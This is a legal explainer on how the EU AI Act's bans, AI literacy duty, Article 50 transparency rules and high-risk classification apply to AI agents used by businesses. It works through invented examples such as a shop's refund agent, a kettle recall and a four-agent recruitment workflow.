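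It is unclear whether the ban on inferring emotions covers text, which is what agents mostly work with. For example, a manager might ask an agent to read the team's emails and report who seems frustrated. The Bundesnetzagentur, following the guidelines, limits the ban to inferences from biometric data such as a voice or a facial expression, so the ban would not cover the emails. But Article 5(1)(f) refers to inferring emotions and does not mention biometric data. An employer that relies on the narrower reading risks the Court of Justice rejecting it, and data protection and employment law would apply to the emails either way.

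### Intimate images and child sexual abuse material

According to the law firm Cooley, the 2026 amendment added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 and also apply to systems already on the market. The first covers realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, made without that person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, including synthetic material, unless national law recognises a defence, such as for police work or testing a system's safeguards.

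Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a provider may not market a system or put it into service if the system is meant to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system "for the purpose of" making the material.

For a deployer, this ban therefore depends on purpose, whereas under the manipulation ban an effect can be enough. If a fashion retailer's marketing agent accidentally produces an indecent picture of a real model, the retailer has not breached the ban, even if the vendor should have built better filters. The preamble explicitly excludes accidental generation. It also makes clear that a deployer that aims to make the banned material breaches the ban even if it uses a lawful tool or gets around the tool's filters. A retailer that builds its own image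 agent must also pass the provider's test, so it needs working safeguards before it puts the agent into service.

### Article 4 in three versions

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Lawmakers have changed the duty to promote AI literacy since it first applied.

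| Version | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 text, applied from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Foster AI literacy, with no general duty on organisations |
| Adopted text, in force since 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with support from the Commission and member states | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |

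The European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024) originally covered staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on the organisation's behalf. The European Commission said its 2025 proposal would substitute public support for "unspecified obligations" on organisations, while keeping the training duties for deployers of high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council instead kept a duty on organisations but softened it. They explained in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that a strict duty to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

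Under the first sentence of the adopted text, providers and deployers still "shall take measures". Nobody has to reach a "sufficient" level of AI knowledge any more, and the article states that organisations need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. An authority can therefore still object if an employer did nothing, but not if one employee knows too little. Some summaries make the change sound larger than it is. Cooley, for instance, describes a shift from organisations having to "ensure" competence to the Commission and member states supporting them, though it adds that the substance of the duty remains.

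### What staff who run agents need to know

A deployer must fit its measures to its staff and systems. Article 4 still requires it to consider the staff's technical knowledge, experience and training, the context in which it uses the system, and the people it uses the system on. Giving everyone the same general online course on chatbots would be a weak response for a team whose agent transfers money.

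At the online shop, the complaints team should know which actions the refund agent can take without approval, which it passes on for approval, what its typical mistakes look like in the payment records, and how to switch it off. Whoever writes the sales agent's instructions needs to know that giving an agent only a target, such as conversions, can push it towards the banned practices. Managers who use an AI office assistant should learn not to ask it about their colleagues' moods. If an outside contractor runs the customer desk, the duty to train staff also covers the contractor's employees, because they operate the agent on the shop's behalf.

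Organisations can largely decide for themselves how to build their staff's knowledge of AI. In answers written before the 2026 amendment, the European Commission said that there was no single right approach, and that companies did not need external training or certificates, or a designated AI officer. Since the amendment relaxed the duty, those answers should still hold. The Commission also keeps a public collection of AI literacy practices, with a set of questions and answers and a recorded webinar. The amendment requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board to adopt recommendations for the Commission and member states.

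Article 4 does not mention records, but a dated note of who received which training on which agent is an easy way to show that the organisation took measures. Both the training and the note need updating when the agent gets a new tool, since a team trained on an agent that only answers questions has not learned to supervise one that issues refunds. From December 2027, a separate and stricter rule on competence and training will apply to staff who supervise high-risk agents.

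## Duties since August 2026: telling people about AI

Article 50 of the Act requires organisations to be open with people who interact with an AI system or encounter content it generated. The article applies regardless of the system's risk class and divides these duties between providers and deployers.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What the duty is | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design a system that interacts directly with people so that they learn they are dealing with AI | The use of AI is obvious |
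| 50(2) | Provider | Put a machine-readable mark on generated or altered audio, images, video and text, and make it detectable | Standard editing; changes that are not substantial |
| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or categorising them by biometric data | None for ordinary businesses |
| 50(4), deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | A lighter form of notice for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
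| 50(4), text | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered a text published to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Human review combined with editorial responsibility |

Each duty also has an exception for certain systems used to fight crime. Under Article 50(5), a notice must be clear, stand out from its surroundings, meet any applicable accessibility rules, and come no later than the first interaction or exposure.

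The fullest explanation of these duties is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. The Commission explained in its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By early November it had posted translations into nearly all of them. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes them as intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. The Slovenian agency AKOS already uses the Commission's four conditions for Article 50(1) in its own guidance.

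The European Commission also reads the exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) as covering only the high-risk rules, although the literal wording is broader. On this reading, a recruitment agent from 2025 that chats with candidates already needs a notice.

### When an agent deals with a person

Article 50(1) applies to AI systems intended to interact directly with people. According to the European Commission, this includes any agent that can interact with the person instructing it, or with others it encounters while making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating contracts. Interaction means a two-way exchange, which can be as short as one message and one reply, and the agent may start it. An agent that emails a customer to ask for a photo of a broken kettle is therefore interacting with her. A delivery notice that nobody can answer probably falls outside Article 50(1).

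The interaction is direct if the agent itself speaks or sends the message. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply and then sends it herself, the customer is dealing with the employee. The Commission says that the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty, so a company cannot avoid it just by having an employee click "approve". Someone has to review the reply properly and send it as the customer's main contact. An employee who approves three hundred drafts an hour is unlikely to meet that standard.

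Communication only between machines requires no notice if the output is not meant to reach a person. The refund agent can therefore send a request to the payment service, or negotiate with a supplier's ordering agent, without disclosing that it is AI. This no longer applies once a human sales clerk joins the exchange.

A provider often cannot reliably tell in advance whom its agent will contact. In that case, the Commission expects it to build disclosure into the agent's architecture, so that the agent identifies itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including one who represents a company. The agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result.

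The form of the notice depends on the channel. An email can carry an AI label at the top. A phone call needs a spoken statement at the start, and a tone alone is not enough. The Commission also rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, general statements such as "Services on this website use AI", and vague names such as "assistant".

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but each new person needs one. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as financial advice, complaints handling and situations where people need to stay aware of an agent's actions. The refund agent handles complaints, so its provider should plan for reminders in long conversations. The agent must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

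### When AI is obvious

No notice is necessary if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". A customer who knows that chatbots exist may still not recognise one, especially if it has a human-sounding voice or a profile picture of a person. Providers can't use the exception for a system open to the general public if vulnerable people, such as children or the elderly, might not realise that it is AI.

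That rules out most customer-service agents, but the exception is more useful inside an organisation. The Commission accepts it for internal assistants whose users have been properly trained and know they are using AI, and for coding assistants available only to professional developers. A shop that trains its staff to use an office agent, as Article 4 encourages, therefore also strengthens the case that the agent needs no notice. That case may not hold for a temporary worker who has had no training.

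### What changed after the May draft

The European Commission's *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (2026), published in May, devoted only three sentences to agents and Article 50(1). They already included the idea that an agent should disclose itself wherever contact with a person is likely. The final text added the naming of the person or organisation behind the agent, the notices to whoever instructs it, the explicit exclusion of backend calls between machines, and the warning about nominal human review.

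Elsewhere the Commission tightened the wording. The draft encouraged providers to ensure that an agent discloses it is AI when asked, and the final text requires them to. The final text also adds an instruction to interpret the "obvious" exception narrowly. It is somewhat more lenient on the timing of notices. The draft warned that a single notice at the start might be inadequate in long or sensitive exchanges, whereas the final text treats one as usually enough.

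### If the deployer removes the notice

Article 50(1) binds only the provider, so on a literal reading the shop does not breach it by deleting the vendor's greeting and renaming the agent Sophie. The shop is still taking a considerable risk, because the change could breach consumer law on misleading practices or, in some cases, turn the shop into a provider. Before launch, a deployer should check that the notice appears in every channel it plans to use, and then leave it unchanged.

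### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) also requires a mark that software can detect but people may not notice. The provider must supply a way to detect the mark, so that someone who doubts a picture or a text can check it. The rule covers text, so the refund agent's written replies need a mark as well as a visible notice.

Much of what an agent produces does not have to be marked as AI-generated. The European Commission excludes intermediate reasoning, web requests, source code, single words and captions, and messages between agents that no person sees. Correcting grammar and translating are exempt as minor changes, but summarising is not, so if an agent condenses an employee's letter to a paragraph, the result must be marked.

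Internal business output can also be exempt, but only if it is strictly technical, only a limited group of staff will see it, and safeguards keep it inside the organisation. A maintenance agent's repair instructions for the shop's own warehouse technicians could qualify.

Providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. This extension did not apply to the notice under Article 50(1).

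The deployer does not have to add machine-readable marks to AI output, but it can easily lose them by, for example, copying a reply into its own email template. It should ask the vendor which marks survive copying and conversion before changing how content leaves the system.

### Emotions and biometric categories

Under Article 50(3), the deployer itself must give the notice. Suppose the shop's phone agent estimates from callers' voices whether they are angry, so it can pass angry callers to an employee. The ban on emotion recognition at work probably does not cover customers, but the shop must tell every caller about the analysis. According to the European Commission, this duty applies even if the shop only analyses recordings later. The notice does not have to give the reason for the analysis, but data protection law separately requires the shop to provide it.

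The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, so it could also cover a system that predicts from a caller's voice whether she is about to cancel an order. The definition is limited to biometric data, so an agent that detects annoyance from the wording of an email does not trigger the duty.

Biometric categorisation means assigning people to categories, such as age or gender, based on their biometric data. In one of the Commission's examples, an exhibition room uses visitors' faces to sort them by age and displays a notice at every entrance. The term does not cover a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.

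All emotion recognition that the Act permits is high-risk, so the deployer will have further duties from December 2027.

### Deepfakes without an intention to deceive

Under the Act, a deepfake is a picture, recording or video made or altered by AI that resembles an "existing" person, thing, place or event and that people would wrongly take to be genuine or true. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone. A marketing agent that improves the look of a kettle in an advertisement may produce a deepfake, because the European Commission includes product pictures that can mislead buyers about the real item. A photograph of the actual kettle in an AI-generated kitchen normally does not count, as long as it doesn't mislead buyers about the product.

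The Commission interprets "existing" very broadly, to cover any person or thing that could plausibly exist. An invented but realistic presenter can therefore be a deepfake, while a dragon cannot. Taken literally, this interpretation would seem to mean that many natural-sounding voice agents produce deepfakes, even if their voices are not copies of anyone's. The Commission justifies its reading by the purpose of the rule, since realistic inventions can deceive people as well as copies can, but a court might find that the text does not allow it.

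People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so the deployer cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark. The label may be less intrusive for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Advertisements qualify for this treatment only in some cases, and the Commission excludes a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers demonstrate a product.

When a company commissions an advertisement without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI, the agency is the deployer, not the company. A deployer outside the EU has to label its deepfakes if it foresees their use in the EU, for instance because it posts them on the open internet. It does not have to label them if they reach the EU through channels it could neither foresee nor control.

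The European Commission's final guidelines treat deepfakes that individuals share on social media in a personal capacity as exempt from labelling. An employee who posts for an employer cannot use this exemption. The Commission's May draft was stricter with individuals: someone who publicly shared a deepfake of a town's mayor to criticise local policy would have had to label it.

### Published text and the human reviewer

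The duty to label text covers only text available to a fairly large, open-ended group of readers, which excludes letters to customers and articles on a company's internal network. The text must also inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. Ordinary advertising and product descriptions fall outside the duty, but the European Commission does not give the same assurance for texts with claims about health, safety or sustainability.

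The deployer does not have to label a text of this kind if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts. A spell-check or a written editorial policy is not enough. Whoever holds editorial responsibility must be easy for the public to identify and contact.

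An agent that publishes without human review cannot meet these conditions, even if its deployer accepts legal responsibility for the text. The Commission explicitly rules out automated review, so having a second agent check the first does not help. The Commission also defines editorial control as control "exercised in practice" over the substance of the text, so a company has only a weak argument that it exercises such control by choosing the agent's topics and sources and keeping the power to delete articles.

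The agent may still publish such articles if they carry a label. Alternatively, it can queue drafts for an editor, whose approval must be the last substantive step. If an agent then rewrites a reviewed article to include new figures, the exception no longer applies, and the article needs a label or another review.

Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish on or after 2 August 2026, even if it was generated before that date. They do not have to retroactively label deepfakes made before then.

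### A kettle recall

Suppose a supplier warns the shop that one batch of kettles can overheat. The shop gives three tasks to an agent it bought from a vendor. The agent phones the supplier's sales desk to arrange replacements, using the cloned voice of the shop's head of purchasing, who has agreed to this. It emails a customer who bought one of the kettles to ask for the batch number. It also posts an article on the shop's website explaining how to recognise a dangerous kettle. Nobody at the shop checks any of this before it goes out.

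| Act | The vendor, as provider | The shop, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | Build in a spoken notice that the caller is an AI agent acting for the shop; mark the audio unless an exception applies | Disclose audibly that the voice is artificial |
| Email | Build in a visible notice that an AI agent is writing for the shop; mark the text | No duty under Article 50 |
| Article | Mark the text | State visibly, at the start, that AI generated the article |

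On the phone, the agent could probably meet both duties with one opening sentence, saying that it is an AI agent calling for the shop and that its voice is computer-generated. Mentioning the voice is safer, because a clerk told only that AI is involved might think the head of purchasing had recorded the message. Article 50 does not require the agent to name the person whose voice it copies. If the clerk transfers the call to her manager, the agent has to repeat the notice, because this is the manager's first interaction with it. If another machine answers, no notice is necessary until a person comes on the line.

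The vendor may be able to omit the machine-readable mark from a live call. The European Commission allows this if marking is not technically feasible, nobody records or stores the audio, and the listener knows it is artificial. Companies often record calls to their sales desks, so the vendor should not count on this exception.

The email is an interaction because the customer is asked to reply. It is private correspondence, so the shop does not have to label it under Article 50(4). If an employee reads the draft, corrects it and sends it as the customer's contact, the notice under Article 50(1) is no longer necessary. The vendor must still mark AI-generated text.

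The article concerns consumer safety, which the Commission lists as a matter of public interest. The shop could avoid the label by having an employee who knows the product check the batch numbers and advice, and by publicly identifying who is responsible for the article. A safety warning is worth checking this way even if the shop does label it. If the agent illustrates the article with a generated picture of the kettle, the deepfake rule may also apply. A picture that shows the batch number in the wrong place could mislead readers about the product, and reviewing the text would not remove the need to label the picture.

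### When the shop built the agent

If the shop developed the agent itself, it has every duty in both columns of the table. The provider's duties are harder to meet, especially marking, because a shop that rents a language model has little control over how the model produces text. The European Commission lets the shop rely on a marking solution from the model's developer or a specialised service, but the shop must be able to show that the solution complies. It must also ensure that people can detect the mark.

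Companies that develop general-purpose models have no marking duty under Article 50 unless they also provide a system. According to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, the Commission encourages them to add marks at the model level. A shop choosing between two models should therefore ask whether text from the API carries a mark and where the public can check it. The Commission considers that the shop's size does not change what is technically feasible, although authorities may take the cost of a solution into account.

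The notice about AI is easier, since the shop writes the agent's instructions and designs its emails. But a language model may not always follow its instructions, so it is more reliable to have ordinary software insert the notice at the top of each email or play it at the start of each call, and to use the model's instructions for how it answers questions about what it is.

### The Code of Practice

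Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content in a process organised by the AI Office. When the Code came out on 10 June 2026, it could not yet serve as a formal compliance tool because the Commission and the AI Board still had to assess it (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained*). According to the European Commission, both have since found it adequate.

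The part of the Code for providers covers marking, which combines digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The part for deployers covers deepfakes and published text. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) describes guidance on where and how to display labels, using a free EU icon or an equivalent. Where a visual label is impossible, as in a podcast, the deployer can use a spoken disclaimer.

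A signatory can point to the Code's measures as evidence of compliance, and authorities will concentrate on whether it follows them. An organisation that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission suggests comparing those methods with the Code in a gap analysis, and warns that authorities will probably ask non-signatories for more information. Authorities may also consider adherence when setting fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

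By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code (European Commission, 2026), up from about 190 at the end of July. The providers' part had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The deployers' part had 219, including Lufthansa, Iberdrola, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. Marketing agencies and news sites make up a large share of the deployers, which makes sense because they publish the content the Code covers.

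Signing the Code would be of little benefit to a shop whose agents only answer customers, because the Code does not cover the notices telling people that they are dealing with AI or that emotion recognition is in use. Signing becomes useful once an agent makes advertisements with realistic people or publishes articles. A company without an editorial department can also use the Code to show that its human review is good enough.

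### Objections to the labelling rules

Conventus Law argued that the May draft went further than the Act on agents, because it required disclosure by default where contact with a person is plausible, not only where it is certain. This would particularly affect agents that browse, schedule or contact people without a fixed counterpart. The criticism seems too strong, because Article 50(1) regulates design, and a provider has to design an agent before anyone knows whom it will interact with. If the duty applied only when contact was certain, a provider could avoid it by selling an agent for general use.

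The criticism is more persuasive against the Commission's later requirement that an agent disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission defends the addition by pointing to the delegation of authority and to accountability for what the agent does. Those are sensible reasons for a law to include such a rule, but they do not show that the AI Act contains one. Most honest businesses will want to name themselves anyway, so the dispute may matter little until an authority tries to penalise a provider over it.

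A notice also does not prove who sent it. The sales clerk in the recall hears that an AI agent is calling for the shop, but a fraudster's agent could say the same. The clerk also does not learn whether the agent is authorised to order four hundred kettles for the shop. The Commission suggests that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible, and mentions the EU's digital identity wallets, which could store proof of an agent's identity and authorisations. Until such proof is common, a supplier that receives an unexpected order from an agent should call the shop back on a number it already has.

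People may also stop reading notices that appear everywhere. The Commission acknowledges this "banner blindness" and wants notices to suit the context. But its list of settings that probably need reminders includes financial advice, insurance, legal and health advice, and complaints, and these make up much of the work of customer-facing agents. A provider can reduce the problem by placing a reminder where it affects a decision, such as just before the customer accepts a settlement, instead of repeating it every few minutes.

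Because the exception lets reviewed text go unlabelled, readers cannot conclude from a missing label that a person wrote an article. The case for the exception is that readers of a safety warning mainly need to know that someone competent has checked it and will answer for mistakes. That is persuasive if the review is real, but readers cannot see how thorough it was. An organisation that uses the exception would do well to record who checked each article, what they checked and when, because an authority that questions a missing label will want evidence of the review.

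## When an agent workflow counts as high-risk

Unlike the bans and the transparency rules, the duties that start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III apply only to high-risk systems. A deployer therefore first has to work out which of its agents are high-risk.

Article 6 of the Act contains two routes into the class. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or is such a product itself, and an outside body has to assess the product before it goes on sale. An agent that adjusts the dose of a hospital infusion pump might come in this way. Office agents come in, if at all, under Article 6(2), which covers the uses listed in Annex III. For them the test has four questions:

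1. Is it an AI system? An agent built on a language model almost certainly is.
2. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? If not, Article 6(2) does not make it high-risk.
3. Does it qualify for one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3), which cover minor tasks? If not, it is high-risk.
4. Does it profile people? If it does, it is high-risk even if its task is minor.

Because profiling defeats every exemption, it often saves time to ask about profiling before going through the exemptions.

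The provider must decide whether an agent workflow is high-risk before placing it on the market or putting it into service, and national market surveillance authorities can overrule that decision. An organisation that builds its own workflow is the provider, so it must classify the workflow itself. A buyer should check the vendor's reasoning, because the buyer's duties depend on the correct classification even if the vendor got it wrong.

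### The Commission's draft guidelines

The most complete guidance on the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of the year. In early December 2026, the draft was still the only version on the Commission's website.

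Even the final guidelines will not be binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard treats the draft as a strong sign of the Commission's approach, which national authorities are likely to follow. A company that classifies an agent differently should therefore keep its reasons on file. The paragraphs on agents drew objections in the consultation, so they may still change.

### What Annex III covers

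Annex III names eight areas, but a system is high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the specific uses listed within them. The table gives a shortened list of these uses, with an invented example of an agent for each area.

| Area | Listed uses | An agent with such a use |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, recognising emotions | Judges from callers' voices whether they are angry |
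| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply | Closes valves when pressure in a water main becomes dangerous |
| Education | Admission, evaluating learning, choosing a level of education, detecting cheating | Marks exams |
| Employment | Recruitment, decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, giving out tasks by behaviour or traits, monitoring performance | Gives the best shifts to the couriers it rates most reliable |
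| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, emergency calls | Decides who receives housing benefit |
| Law enforcement | Among others, evaluating evidence and assessing the risk of reoffending | Rates witness statements for the police |
| Migration and borders | Among others, assessing the risk a traveller poses and helping to examine visa applications | Recommends whether to grant a visa |
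| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges, resolving disputes out of court, influencing elections | Applies case law to a dispute for a judge |

The list of high-risk uses is closed, and the European Commission can add to it only through a formal legal act. An agent can work in one of the eight areas without being high-risk. In one of the Commission's examples, an assistant answers new employees' questions about company policies and training schedules. It works within personnel management but plays no part in hiring, and it is not high-risk as long as it does not affect employees' terms of work or feed into their appraisals.

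Article 6 classifies AI systems by their use, so an agent's degree of autonomy doesn't affect whether it is high-risk. The refund agent sends money to customers without asking anyone and is not high-risk, while a program that suggests what order to read job applications in is high-risk. In its consultation response, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) asks the Commission to take autonomy into account and to exclude most tools that people meaningfully oversee. That would bring the classification closer to many people's intuitions about agents, but guidelines can't add a criterion that lawmakers left out.

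### The assistant sold for everything

The intended purpose of an office assistant that can do almost anything is hard to define. The European Commission, in paragraph 12 of the draft, treats such a system as also intended for high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For an assistant built on a current language model, such uses include much of Annex III. A disclaimer alone is not enough, so a provider that wants to keep its system out of the high-risk class must describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its material.

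The DIHK objects that this makes intended purpose hard to distinguish from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose. The objection has some force because Article 3 ties the purpose to what the provider specifies, while paragraph 12 also counts what users might foreseeably do. The Commission's best defence is that a provider that advertises an assistant for any office task has specified a purpose that includes ranking applicants. This defence is weaker when the provider has written very little about what the assistant is for.

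Small developers also worry that a modest product will count as high-risk because it contains a powerful model. In its consultation response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), ACT, a trade association for small technology firms, asks the Commission to confirm that such a product will not count as high-risk if the developer consistently limits its purpose. The draft guidelines already suggest this. For example, the refund agent's model could rank job applicants, but the agent is not sold for that purpose.

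On a literal reading, paragraph 12 means that a firm using a general-purpose assistant to book meeting rooms would have to supervise it as if it ranked job applicants, because the Act attaches deployers' duties to high-risk systems rather than high-risk uses. An authority would have little reason to pursue that firm, but a buyer can avoid the problem by choosing a product whose provider consistently excludes high-risk uses and then respecting the exclusion. A deployer that uses such a product to rank applicants anyway may take on the provider's duties.

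### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions. The European Commission wants them interpreted narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

The exemption for a narrow procedural task covers work such as turning free text into structured data, sorting documents into categories and finding duplicates. A system that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for can qualify, as can one that identifies incomplete forms so they can go back to the applicant. The Commission's most detailed example is a system that scans visa papers, files them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" and marks exact duplicates. The same system would lose the exemption if it hid documents, labelled some as more useful than others or suggested what the officer should do next.

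A system may also improve the result of a completed human activity, for example by looking for contradictions in a finished report or converting an approved text into an accessible format. It may not materially change the result, or alter the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. An agent that corrects the grammar of a manager's written appraisal fits this description, but one that changes "excellent" to "satisfactory" does not.

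The exemption for detecting decision-making patterns allows the AI system a more substantial role. The standard example is a tool that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. It may lead someone to reconsider a grade, but only after the teacher has finished grading, and only through a proper human review that looks again at what the teacher considered. The Commission expects the tool to explain any discrepancy it flags.

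Finally, a system may do preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or linking files. In the Commission's example, a system gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without evaluating the case. Once a system recommends a result in a particular case, its work is no longer preparatory.

All four conditions are subject to a general proviso that the system must not materially influence the outcome of the decision. The draft is a little unclear about how the proviso relates to the conditions. The Commission writes that there is no separate assessment of risk beyond the four conditions, but also that the conditions must be interpreted in light of the proviso. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, wants the Commission to state clearly that material influence rules out an exemption even where a condition seems to be met, according to CADE's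 *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The DIHK, a German business group, complains that "material influence" is too vague to apply.

Suppose an agent condenses each CV to five lines for a recruiter. The work looks preparatory because the agent gives no score and recommends nobody, but the language model chooses what to include, and a recruiter who reads only the summary won't learn about anything it omits, such as a year of warehouse work. The European Commission accepts tools that display an unaltered employment history and rejects competence profiles that determine who reaches the shortlist. A five-line summary lies between the two, so an employer that wants the exemption would be safer with an agent that copies facts into fixed fields and links to the full CV.

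Neither the provider nor the deployer of an exempt system has any of the Act's high-risk duties. The provider must still write down its assessment and register the system in a public EU database, where the Commission encourages buyers to look it up. If a vendor calls its recruitment product exempt but the database has no entry for it, the buyer should ask the vendor why.

### Profiling

The Act uses the definition of profiling from data protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. Every AI system processes data automatically, so a system profiles someone if it uses personal data to evaluate them.

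According to the European Commission, merely sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A customs system that assesses a shipment's risk from its route and contents does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods. A system can also profile someone other than the person its decision is about. Another of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring pattern. That task could qualify for an exemption, but the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews, which is profiling and makes the tool high-risk.

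An agent with memory can start profiling people without any change to its official task. For example, a scheduling agent that books interviews at times convenient for both sides does not evaluate applicants. But it starts evaluating their reliability if it records which applicants answer late or ask to move appointments and uses those records to predict who will turn up.

### Why human approval does not change the class

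A high-risk agent remains high-risk even if an employee approves whatever it proposes. The European Commission explains in paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft that the class depends on what the system is for, which human review does not change. The Act also requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so if oversight removed a system from the class, providers that met the high-risk requirements would no longer have to follow them.

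Employees' work can still serve as evidence of how narrow the agent's task is. If a recruiter reads every application in full and an agent only files them, her work supports the vendor's claim that the agent only does filing. Adding an approval button to an agent that ranks applications does not support a similar claim.

In the consultation, ACT asked that human involvement count in favour of a lower risk class when it is genuine and can change the outcome. CADE reports that CDT Europe objected that some of the draft's examples already wrongly suggest that oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class, and warned of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

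CDT Europe has the better argument, at least for ranking. An employer with three hundred applications uses a ranking agent so that nobody has to read them all. A recruiter who studies the top forty can overrule the agent about any of them, but she cannot correct a mistake about the applicant ranked 250th. The European Commission describes a similar problem in its example of background checks, where applicants flagged as "high risk" may be excluded before a caseworker opens the file, even though the process formally includes a review.

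### When linked agents count as one system

Under paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission assesses several AI systems as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A system that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision. The Commission expressly applies this to agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as the actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Otherwise, a provider could avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts that seem harmless. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the typical case as AI agents that provide data to a decision-making system.

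Under paragraph 76, procedural and preparatory functions can stay exempt, even when linked to a high-risk system, if they are genuinely separable from it and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

The Commission restates the rule less carefully in paragraph 90. Taken literally, that paragraph denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", whether or not the parts jointly influence a decision. Three linked agents that file CVs, book interviews and confirm receipt of applications would then be high-risk simply because they are linked. The broad wording is probably a drafting mistake. The paragraph also cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when the Commission evidently meant paragraph 75. The narrower rule in paragraph 75 makes more sense, and the final version should make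 clear that it applies.

The DIHK argues that many agents only transfer information, handle documents or coordinate work, and that the Commission should not presume them high-risk just because several AI components interact. This is a fair criticism of paragraph 90, but the DIHK directs it at paragraphs 75 and 76, which contain no such presumption. The DIHK also points out that businesses now combine agents from different vendors with open-source components and rule-based tools, and that if one of these does profiling, all of them may become high-risk. This objection is harder to answer, because a vendor whose agent copies text from one form to another cannot know that a customer has connected it to a ranking agent.

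### A recruitment workflow of four agents

Suppose the online shop receives three hundred applications for twenty warehouse jobs. One agent copies experience, qualifications and licences from the CVs into a table. Another compares each entry with the job description and ranks the applicants. A third invites the top forty and books their interviews, and a fourth drafts rejections for the rest. A personnel officer glances at the list and clicks "send".

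Taken alone, the parsing agent is exempt. The European Commission's draft gives almost the same example, a system that organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the exemption for preparatory tasks. Either exemption would probably apply. The scheduling agent is also exempt if someone gives it the names of the applicants to interview. In the Commission's example, such a system can record that an applicant needs a sign language interpreter and arrange the interview accordingly, and still be exempt.

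The ranking agent is high-risk. Job matching and ranking is the first item in the Commission's list of high-risk recruitment tools, and no exemption applies because the agent profiles applicants.

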